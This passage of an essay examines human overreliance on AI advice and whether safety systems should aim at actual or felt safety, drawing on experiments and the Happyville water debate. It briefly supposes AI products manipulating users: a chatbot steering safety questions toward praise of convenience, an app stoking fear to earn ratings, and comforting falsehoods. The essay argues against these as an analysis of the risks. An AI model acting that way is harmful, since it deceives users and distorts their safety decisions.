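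The pause made almost no difference overall. People who had to pause got 57% of the questions right, compared with 56% for those who didn't. Since the AI was wrong on three of every 12 questions, these averages imply that people who had to pause did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. The pause seems to have reduced mistakes on questions the AI got wrong while adding some on questions it got right. The benefit was clearer among people who said they enjoyed thinking hard.

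Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such prompts failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing functions have sometimes worsened automation bias, and that doctors tire of alerts.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, and put errors into three of the five tasks. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another imagine what would happen if a key step changed, a third do both, and a fourth did neither.

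People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, though the difference was significant only from the group that imagined changes, not from the group that had no prompt. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly that people with no prompt had. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add the prompt to look for assumptions to a writing tool.

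### Less reliance or better reliance

A method can reduce overreliance by making people trust all advice less, even when it is right. Bo, Wan and Anderson designed an experiment to detect this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

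One group saw the plain advice, another saw it with a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted. The fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that people would behave the same way if more of the advice were good.

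| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right choices if 50% of the advice is good | Right choices if 90% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly increased how often people rejected bad advice. They also seemed to make people reject good advice more often, although those increases could be due to chance. If the increases are real, both methods would help with a model that is wrong half the time and do harm with one that is usually right. An experimenter who includes many errors in order to have enough to study may therefore recommend a method that makes people worse at using an accurate system.

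Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. This is surprising because the reminder was the same for every answer, so it couldn't indicate which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question. But it didn't significantly improve the balance for the bean jars, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. The experiment took about ten minutes, while Tesla drivers had a month to learn how to dismiss their reminders.

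People also had trouble telling when they had chosen badly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Since the experimenters controlled how often its advice was wrong, their results don't depend on its normal error rate. But a newer model's mistakes may look more convincing, which could make the same prompts less effective.

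*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found another way to make people rely on AI less. It also notes that researchers have tested most such methods on questions with right and wrong answers, and far fewer on writing, where interruptions are more annoying. Relying on AI less helps people only if they write something better or keep a skill they need.

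### Practice with failures

People might learn when to trust a system by seeing it fail. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with another 126 people, telling them whether the AI's scores were too high, too low or accurate. After each of ten practice photographs, people also found out whether their final answer was right. About three-quarters of those shown misleading scores now recognized the problem, but their accuracy gains were still only about 7 or 8 points, not significantly better than before.

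The practice made participants distrust the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as good as before. People with overconfident AI followed less wrong advice than before but rejected more right advice. Ten photographs, of which the AI got about three wrong, were probably too few for anyone to learn which pictures were difficult for it.

Practice may work better when it teaches people to check a system's advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated control system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, but not all of it.

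*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the work by Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that many experiments gave people little chance to learn from working with the AI. Poor results in an hour-long experiment don't rule out better ones after months of feedback. In ordinary work, though, people may not find out which answers were wrong.

Planted errors can give reviewers feedback on how well they catch mistakes. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and tells the screeners afterwards. This gives screeners something to find and shows their managers how often they miss it. An office could similarly plant errors in AI summaries. If 2% of summaries contain real errors and the office adds errors to another 3%, a reviewer has an error to find in about one summary in 20 instead of one in 50. The share of planted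 errors that reviewers catch can also be used to estimate the share of real ones they catch, provided the two look alike. Somebody has to create the planted errors and reliably remove them before anyone uses the summaries.

### Changing how much the system does

Another option is to stop asking people to judge every output. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the pairs in those experiments did 0.22 standard deviations better than the person or AI alone, but the margin of error was far too wide to be sure of a benefit.

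In the checking example, a system that recognized hard cases could pass them to a person and handle the rest. People would then need no particular level of trust. But a system that is confidently wrong will fail to recognize some hard cases and will handle them itself.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose sorting an AI agent's actions by risk. The agent could take low-risk actions alone, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones and need independent verification for high-risk ones. The sorting depends mostly on L, the harm an error would do. It would work better if it also depended on p, since an agent may be very reliable at a high-stakes task and unreliable at a trivial one.

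Giving people only part of an answer is less promising. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

### Whether people dislike what works

The figures reported by Buçinca and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, average ratings were lower with a forced pause than without one, both for wanting to use the system (3.62 versus 3.78) and for trusting it (3.72 versus 3.91), but both differences could be due to chance. People did find the designs with a pause significantly more complex. Those who liked or trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong.

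In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people rated the plain advice as more helpful than any of the three altered versions. But the reminder was the only version that improved the balance of reliance, and it took almost no extra time. Highlighting was the least popular version and was less effective than the reminder. Implied answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the bean jars, relative to their first attempt.

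Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that people rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. The prompt to look for assumptions took less mental effort than both prompts together. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions prompt and only one preferred no prompt.

People tend to prefer advice that doesn't slow them down or raise doubts, but the most annoying interruption isn't necessarily the most effective. A company that kept whichever version its users rated highest would still drop the reminder along with the less effective methods.

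### A system that changes every month

People need time to learn how reliable a system is, and an update can make what they have learned out of date. In the checking example, suppose the error rate on hard cases starts at 30% and halves every month. After four months it is below 2%, and hard cases are no longer worth checking. Someone who keeps checking them wastes only about ten seconds per case on average.

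A change for the worse does more harm. An update can improve a system overall and still make it worse at some tasks. If the error rate rose from 2% to 5% in easy cases and stayed at 30% in hard ones, checking only the hard cases would take 2.8 minutes per case, and it would be better to check everything. But someone who never checks easy cases has no way to notice the change.

Even regular checks may be too slow. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 5% one takes about 610 checks of each version, by the formula used earlier to compare two versions of a route planner. A person who checks 20 easy cases a day would need a month, by which time the next version would be out. If 100 colleagues each checked one randomly chosen easy case a day and shared the results, they would have enough checks in just over six days. Developers could help by reporting which kinds of task became more or less reliable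 with each update.

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They suggest that a run of good experiences raises reliance faster than the evidence warrants, and that serious failures are too rare to bring it back down. They don't measure the gap, but the idea fits the drivers who became more distracted during a month with partial automation.

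People also have less room to improve a more accurate system. At 92.4% accuracy, the reviewer who caught 60% of errors could overrule almost 5% of right answers before adding more errors than they fixed. At 99%, the limit is 0.6%. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since Ibrahim and colleagues expect more capable models to make more convincing mistakes. As AI improves, more tasks will probably resemble the fake hotel reviews, where people made the AI's judgments worse, rather than the bird photographs, where people improved them.

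## Which one a system should aim for: the arguments

Even if people trusted every system exactly as much as they should, developers would still have to decide what a system should aim for. A route planner with perfect information about how dangerous each street is and how safe it feels would still need a rule for choosing a route. It could reduce harm and ignore feelings, or count felt safety as a benefit in itself. It could also use felt safety to get people to accept protection, or try to make people feel exactly as safe as they are. Economists have debated a similar choice since 1992, using the example of a fictional town's drinking water.

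### The water in Happyville

In *Trouble in Happyville* (1992), the economist Paul Portney asked readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town with 1,000 adults and an above-average cancer rate. Everyone in town believes that a natural substance in the water may be causing the cancers, and each person would really pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for an anti-cancer activist group, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened. Portney asked whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance is $1,000,000, zero or something in between.

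Economists usually measure benefits by what people would pay, which gives a million. Someone who counts only harm would answer zero, because the treatment prevents no cancer.

In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) argued that policy should usually follow statistics on harm rather than public fear, because people make predictable mistakes about risk. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with its experts' rankings. The public's main health concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, but the experts rated none of the public's top five as a high risk. They gave high ratings to indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the public ranked at the bottom. The agency noted that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's list.

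Aiming for actual safety looks more humane when people are unaware of a real danger than it does in Happyville. In *Environmental Policy When People's Preferences Are Inconsistent, Non-Welfaristic, or Simply Not Developed*, Johansson-Stenman (2002) described a town whose public water contains radon, which raises the risk of lung cancer. The residents have never heard of the link, so they would pay nothing to remove the radon. Most people would still want the authorities to act. Telling the residents about the risk might not help much, since people who have drunk the water for decades and can't move may persuade themselves that the risk is negligible. Johansson-Stenman argues that policy should serve people's welfare and treat their preferences only as evidence about it. In *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, he accepts that this sometimes means some paternalism.

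An AI system that learns from approval would address what people worry about, even when something else is more dangerous, just as a director who did whatever the residents asked would treat the harmless water and leave the radon.

One objection to counting only harm is that people may disagree with experts about values as well as facts. Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. He argued that their priorities partly reflect views about which victims deserve more protection and where government should intervene, so correcting their estimates of how many people each risk kills wouldn't remove the disagreement. Experts make mistakes too, and Johansson-Stenman suggests that they may underestimate unlikely catastrophes because they lack good tools for quantifying them.

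A developer who counts only harm can accept much of this. If a city thinks an injury to a child is twice as bad as the same injury to an adult, the planner can give it twice the weight. The planner can also allow for the chance that the experts are wrong. But in Happyville the experts are as sure as they can be that there are no victims, so neither adjustment justifies spending anywhere near a million dollars, which leaves only the residents' fear as a reason to spend that much.

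### Fear as a cost

People in Happyville lie awake at night even though the water is harmless. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, therefore built a framework in which well-being depends on both objective and perceived risk. Perceived risk matters partly because fear is unpleasant and partly because it affects what people do. Leaving out their behaviour for now, a simple version is

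total loss = objective harm + cost of fear + cost of the measure

Suppose that $700 of each resident's $1,000 is for the cancers they think they would avoid, and $300 is for peace of mind. They would get nothing for the $700, but they would get a real benefit for the $300 if the treatment calmed them. That benefit would be worth $300,000 a year, so a treatment plant would be worth building at $200 a person but not at $500.

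There may also be a cheaper way to reduce the fear. Johansson-Stenman's framework includes rules for spending money on information. If an outside laboratory that residents trusted could halve their fear for $20 a person, each would gain $150 of relief. The plant could then add only $150 more, so it would no longer be worth $200. Portney rules this out by making the residents impossible to convince, but real developers can usually try to convince people.

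People can overestimate a risk and still undervalue a reduction in it. Suppose a measure cuts a risk from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, but people think it cuts the risk from 10 in a million to 9.5. They are far too frightened, but they perceive only half of the reduction, so they would pay too little for it. Johansson-Stenman (2002) says this seems to be the usual pattern, because people tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. A company that judged its safety updates by how much safer customers felt could therefore undervalue good ones, even if its customers were very anxious.

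A more serious problem is that counting fear can reward people for causing it. Portney also considered a case in which an industrial company has polluted the water and the residents sue. If the benefit of removing the harmless substance is $1,000,000 a year, he asked, should the company pay that much in annual damages? Many people who would let the residents spend their own money on peace of mind would hesitate to make someone else pay for it.

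A developer could also be tempted to frighten users. A home-security app might send alarming messages about passing strangers, then earn high ratings by saying that everything is fine. To prevent this, its developers would have to compare users' fear with what they would have felt without the app, so that the app got no credit for relieving fear it had caused.

### Bracelets for newborns

Security theatre describes measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. Mother Jones' *security theater* (2009) quotes Bruce Schneier's example of office buildings where a guard checks photo IDs, although nobody has explained how having one makes a visitor less dangerous. *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007) reports that the head of airport security dropped a ban on cigarette lighters on American flights after two years, called it security theatre and admitted that it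 had wasted resources. A terrorist could light a bomb with small batteries instead.

But *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defended one case of security theater. A hospital where Schneier's friends had just had a baby put radio tags on newborns' ankles, and an alarm sounded if a baby passed through the ward's doors. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or about 11 a year. That was one baby in 375,000, while one in 145 died in infancy. At $5 a bracelet, tagging all 4 million babies born each year would cost $20 million, or almost $2 million per abduction prevented, even if the tags prevented every abduction. Schneier thought that hospitals used them mainly to reassure mothers.

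The bracelets do more than make people feel safe. Their maker reported that the system had stopped an abduction at a hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina, though Shostack + Friends Blog's *No Child Left Untagged* (2005) remarks that the story reads like a press release.

If fear counts as a harm, a calmer first night with a baby could be well worth $5. A mother who worries less about abduction also gives up no useful precaution, as long as the nurses keep watching the doors. The lighter ban, by contrast, used screeners' time and took passengers' belongings every day. Comfort is therefore easier to defend when it takes little money, time or property and leads nobody to drop a precaution. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain not to worry is much harder to defend, because that person may not seek care.

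### Why a director who doesn't believe in the danger may still treat the water

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two well-meaning directors deciding whether to treat water that residents wrongly believe is unsafe. A populist director maximizes welfare according to the residents' beliefs, so he may well treat the water. A paternalistic director uses his own beliefs and knows the water is harmless, but he may treat it too, because he has to account for how the residents respond.

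Suppose that residents are afraid of their tap water and buy bottled water, which costs each of them $400 more a year. They would go back to the tap if the town treated the water, at a cost of $200 a person. The treatment would prevent no illness, but each resident would save $200 overall. If only 40% of them bought bottled water, the average saving on bottled water would be $160 a person, less than the cost of treatment, and the paternalist would not treat the water.

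The same reasoning works more generally. Let r be the amount of treatment, x the amount of tap water people drink, and W their actual welfare before the cost of treatment, c(r). The net gain from a little more treatment is

∂W/∂r + (∂W/∂x) × (dx/dr) − c′(r)

The first term is the direct protection, which is zero in Happyville. The second is the effect of people changing how much they drink. If people had correct beliefs, they would already drink the best amount for them, so a small change wouldn't matter and this term would be zero. Frightened people drink too little, so for them ∂W/∂x is positive. Treatment makes them drink more, so the whole term is positive. If it is larger than the cost of treatment, treating harmless water makes people better off.

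The sign reverses when people are overconfident. Let x now be how much drivers rely on a driving aid. If they already rely on it too much, ∂W/∂x is negative, and an improvement that makes them rely on it more loses part of its direct benefit. This is the same problem as risk compensation and complacency.

A developer who cares only about real harm still needs to know how people feel, because fear can lead people to choose something more dangerous. Residents who are afraid of harmless tap water could become ill if they drink from an untested well instead. Similarly, a cyclist who feels frightened on a safe track might switch to a dangerous road.

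### Reassurance as a way to get people to use something

Felt safety can also be a means of getting people to accept protection, as Slotkin argues. Whether it pays to reassure people depends on how much safer the technology is and what people do once they feel safe. Compared with a world without the system, harm is

(1 − a) + a × h × (1 + b)

where a is the share of people who use the system, h is the harm to a user as a fraction of what it would be without the system, and b is the extra risk that users take. The first part is the harm to people who don't use it.

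In this invented example, a reassuring campaign raises use from 30% to 60%, but users then take 20% more risk.

| Harm to users (h) | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

Reassurance works well if the system halves the harm, but if the system cuts it by only 10%, reassurance leaves people worse off than if the system didn't exist. The break-even point is h = 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71, where h is the fraction of the harm that remains, so the system has to cut the harm by at least 29% compared with what it replaces.

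In the middle row, with h = 0.8 and 20% more risk, a user suffers 0.96 times the harm of a non-user, so every new user is slightly safer than before. Total harm still rises, because existing users lose more than new users gain. A company that surveyed only its new users would wrongly conclude that the campaign had worked.

These results depend heavily on b. A robotaxi passenger has few ways to take more risk, and if b is zero, reassurance reduces harm whenever the car is safer at all. The argument for reassurance is much weaker for a car whose driver must keep watching the road.

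Using felt safety as a means also seems to justify any reassurance that works, even if it is false. But honest reassurance may reduce harm almost as much. Suppose plain facts persuade only half as many new people as the campaign does, so use rises to 45%, but nobody takes more risk. If the system halves harm for its users, total harm is then 0.775, close to the campaign's 0.76. If h = 0.9, total harm falls to 0.955, whereas the campaign raises it to 1.05.

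Slotkin's best example of honest persuasion comes from Oslo and Helsinki, which rebuilt streets and lowered speed limits over many years. Officials defended the changes in public long enough for results to appear, and in 2019 neither city had a pedestrian or cyclist death. The two cities show that officials can explain a change without pretending it is popular or painless, though two successes can't prove that the public explanation made the difference.

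### Feelings that match the facts

If people felt exactly as safe as they were, they would be careful where care was useful and relaxed elsewhere. They would also accept good protection without anyone having to trick them. But it isn't obvious what it means for a feeling to match a probability, or how afraid someone should be of a one-in-a-million chance of injury.

In *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*, Kaj Sotala disputes the view that nobody should ever feel safe because something bad could always happen. He compares fear with the alert levels of an American army unit. At the highest level, the soldiers are in their vehicles with the engines running. At the lowest, most can rest, and the unit needs an hour's notice to move. Commanders don't keep every unit on full alert just because an attack is possible, since that would exhaust the soldiers and burn fuel. In the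 same way, feeling safe means that the brain has judged a threat unlikely enough to get on with other things, even though the threat isn't zero.

The threshold can still be quite low. A person with a 1% chance of being attacked each day has a 97% chance of being attacked within a year, so constant unease might make sense for them. Most people face a much lower risk. Sotala also points out that alertness is useful only against certain threats. Fear prepares the body to run or fight, which helps against a stalker but not against an infectious disease. He says constant fear of an AI catastrophe doesn't help either, because solving that problem would take calm thinking and rest.

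The right amount of fear depends on both the size of the risk and what caution can achieve. An airline passenger in turbulence can reasonably relax, because worrying won't help fly the plane. A cyclist passing a supermarket exit should probably be more alert than she is, because a glance to the side might prevent a crash.

However, accurate feelings about safety don't prevent injuries by themselves. A developer who aimed only to close the perception gap could succeed by making people afraid of a dangerous junction and still routing them through it. Accuracy is a good standard for the information a planner gives its users, but its developers also have to count harm if it is to choose safer routes.

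### Changing the facts, informing and manipulating

A city can make a frightening crossing feel safer by installing a traffic signal, by truthfully telling people that nobody has been hurt there in ten years, or by putting up a cheerful "safe crossing" sign and changing nothing else. People might give the same rating for how safe they feel in all three cases.

Making people safer is arguably the most honest way to make them feel safe, and it may also be the most persuasive. Slotkin reports that hospitals' apologies for errors worked best when patients could see that the hospital had investigated and changed something.

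Informing people is honest too, but it often fails to reassure them. Sunstein cites evidence that when people discuss a very unlikely danger, their concern rises even if most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance. He also describes a study by Slovic of 45 imaginary news reports about nuclear power, in which bad news damaged trust far more than good news built it. An accident in another state had a powerful effect on trust, while a year without safety problems had very little. So the director of Happyville may have done nothing wrong.

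Manipulation is harder to define, because even a true statement can manipulate. In other research by Slovic, people who learned that a technology had large benefits came to think its risks were low, although nobody had told them about the risks. A chatbot could exploit this by answering questions about a product's safety with praise for its convenience.

One useful test is whether the method would still work if people knew how it worked and why the designer chose it. A traffic signal passes easily. The hospital bracelet probably passes, since a mother can know how rare abductions are and still like having an alarm on the door. The photo-ID check fails because it comforts people only if they don't ask what it is for.

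Governments often use nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, and many would do badly on this test. Fabian and Pykett (2021) describe an alternative called boosts, which openly teach people psychological insights to help them make better decisions themselves. For example, a route planner could tell riders that most people underestimate the danger of driveways. Teaching riders this would take longer than changing the colour of a route on the map, but they could use what they learned on streets the planner had never rated.

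### Playing down safety to keep people careful

If people take more risk when they notice protection, a designer has a reason to make a system seem less safe than it is. Suppose everyone already has a system that halves harm, and they take 20% more risk because of it. Harm is then 60% of what it would be without the system. If exaggerated warnings made people as careful as before, harm would fall to 50%.

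The warnings backfire when people can refuse the system. If 30% of people use it and take no extra risk, and the warnings scare half of them away, harm rises from 0.85 to 0.925. Understatement can therefore work only on people who can't or won't stop using the system, which makes it harder to justify. It also gives them bad information for other decisions, such as which car to buy.

Saying nothing usually has the same advantage without requiring a lie. A carmaker can leave stability control unmentioned, for example, and still describe it accurately to anyone who asks. Honest messages can also frighten people. Sunstein notes that some of the most effective campaigns against smoking appeal to emotion. Smoking is dangerous, so such campaigns can bring people's feelings closer to the facts.

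### Comforting people with a falsehood

The director of Happyville could build an empty shed for $10 a person, label it a treatment plant and announce that the water is now clean. The residents would stop worrying, and the water was already harmless. If we count only fear, harm and money, the shed gives $300 of relief for $10, which is a much better deal than a real plant at $200.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the experts are wrong. If they are, a real plant would protect the residents, while the shed would leave them drinking a carcinogen with no reason to look for another source. Even if the experts are right, the residents would pay for something they didn't receive, and the shed would confirm their mistaken belief that the water had been dangerous.

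Users might also discover that they were misled. In the adoption example, suppose the reassuring campaign relied on a lie, and that discovery would cut use to 10%. Because the system halves harm for those who use it, total harm would then be 0.95 of what it would be without the system. If the lie goes undiscovered, the figure is 0.76, compared with 0.775 for the honest message, so honesty leads to less expected harm if the chance of discovery is more than about 8%. A chatbot that tells the same lie to millions of people can hardly count on the chance being lower than that. Slovic's results on trust suggest that winning users back would also be slow.

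The falsehood may not be necessary. A director who builds the real plant can say, "This removes the substance, and our tests found that it was harmless." Someone stuck in a lift can be told that the brakes hold the car without electricity and that they don't need to do anything. If Sotala is right that feeling safe doesn't require believing there is no risk, true statements will often be enough.

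### When the risk falls on other people

A passenger may accept a little more danger in exchange for a smoother ride, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the car hasn't agreed to that danger. Suppose a setting that brakes later adds one serious pedestrian injury per 10 million trips, and the passenger on each trip values the smoother ride at 10 cents. The smoother rides are worth $1 million in total, so the setting would pass a test that only adds up everyone's gains and losses if the injury were valued at less than that.

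Objecting to every such trade would be too strict, since any speed limit above walking pace trades pedestrians' safety for drivers' time. But the company sells rides to passengers, not pedestrians, so it shouldn't decide how much risk pedestrians face. A regulator or city council, which answers to both, could limit the risk to people outside the car and let the company make the ride as pleasant as it likes within that limit.

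Slovic and Sunstein differ on how much say the public should have. Slovic favours sharing real power with citizens, partly because people don't trust decisions made without them. Sunstein worries that more participation in technical questions would simply spread fear. The public could instead decide how much an injury to a bystander should count, while experts estimate how many such injuries there will be. This wouldn't satisfy Happyville's residents, who reject the experts' estimate, but it would show what the disagreement is about.

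Portney also assumed that all 1,000 residents were afraid. If 100 of them weren't, a shared plant would make them pay for their neighbours' peace of mind, while filters in individual homes would not. Like the filters, much AI software can serve people individually, giving one rider the calm route and another the safest one, as long as the choice doesn't endanger anyone else.

### An informed wish for comfort

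Suppose a cyclist knows that the quiet streets carry one more serious injury per million trips than the track, but still prefers them. If she rides 400 times a year, she accepts an extra risk of one in 2,500 a year for something she enjoys every day. Many people take larger risks on a ski slope. A planner that left out the route, or put it at the bottom of the list, would wrongly treat her preference as a mistake.

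Most people seem to share this intuition. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) ran two experiments in which participants could interfere with another person's choice. The rate of interference fell by more than 60% when the other person was fully informed about the choice. This doesn't prove that the participants were right, but it fits the idea that ignorance is the main excuse for overriding someone.

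If a system has to override people, it may be better to do so openly. Treger found in *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves* that people prefer compulsory government policies to nudges on matters of their own safety and health. A company doesn't have a government's authority, so the finding may not carry over, but it casts doubt on the assumption that hidden steering is the gentler option.

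A person's informed wishes can conflict. Someone with OCD may know that reassurance sustains their fear and still beg a chatbot for it. Johansson-Stenman (2002) observes that people often want to restrict their own choices, and takes this as a sign that they care more about their welfare than about getting what they want at the time. The chatbot could let the person decide while calm, perhaps with a therapist, how often it should answer the same question. If it later declines to say for the fourth time that the stove is off, it is following the person's own instruction.
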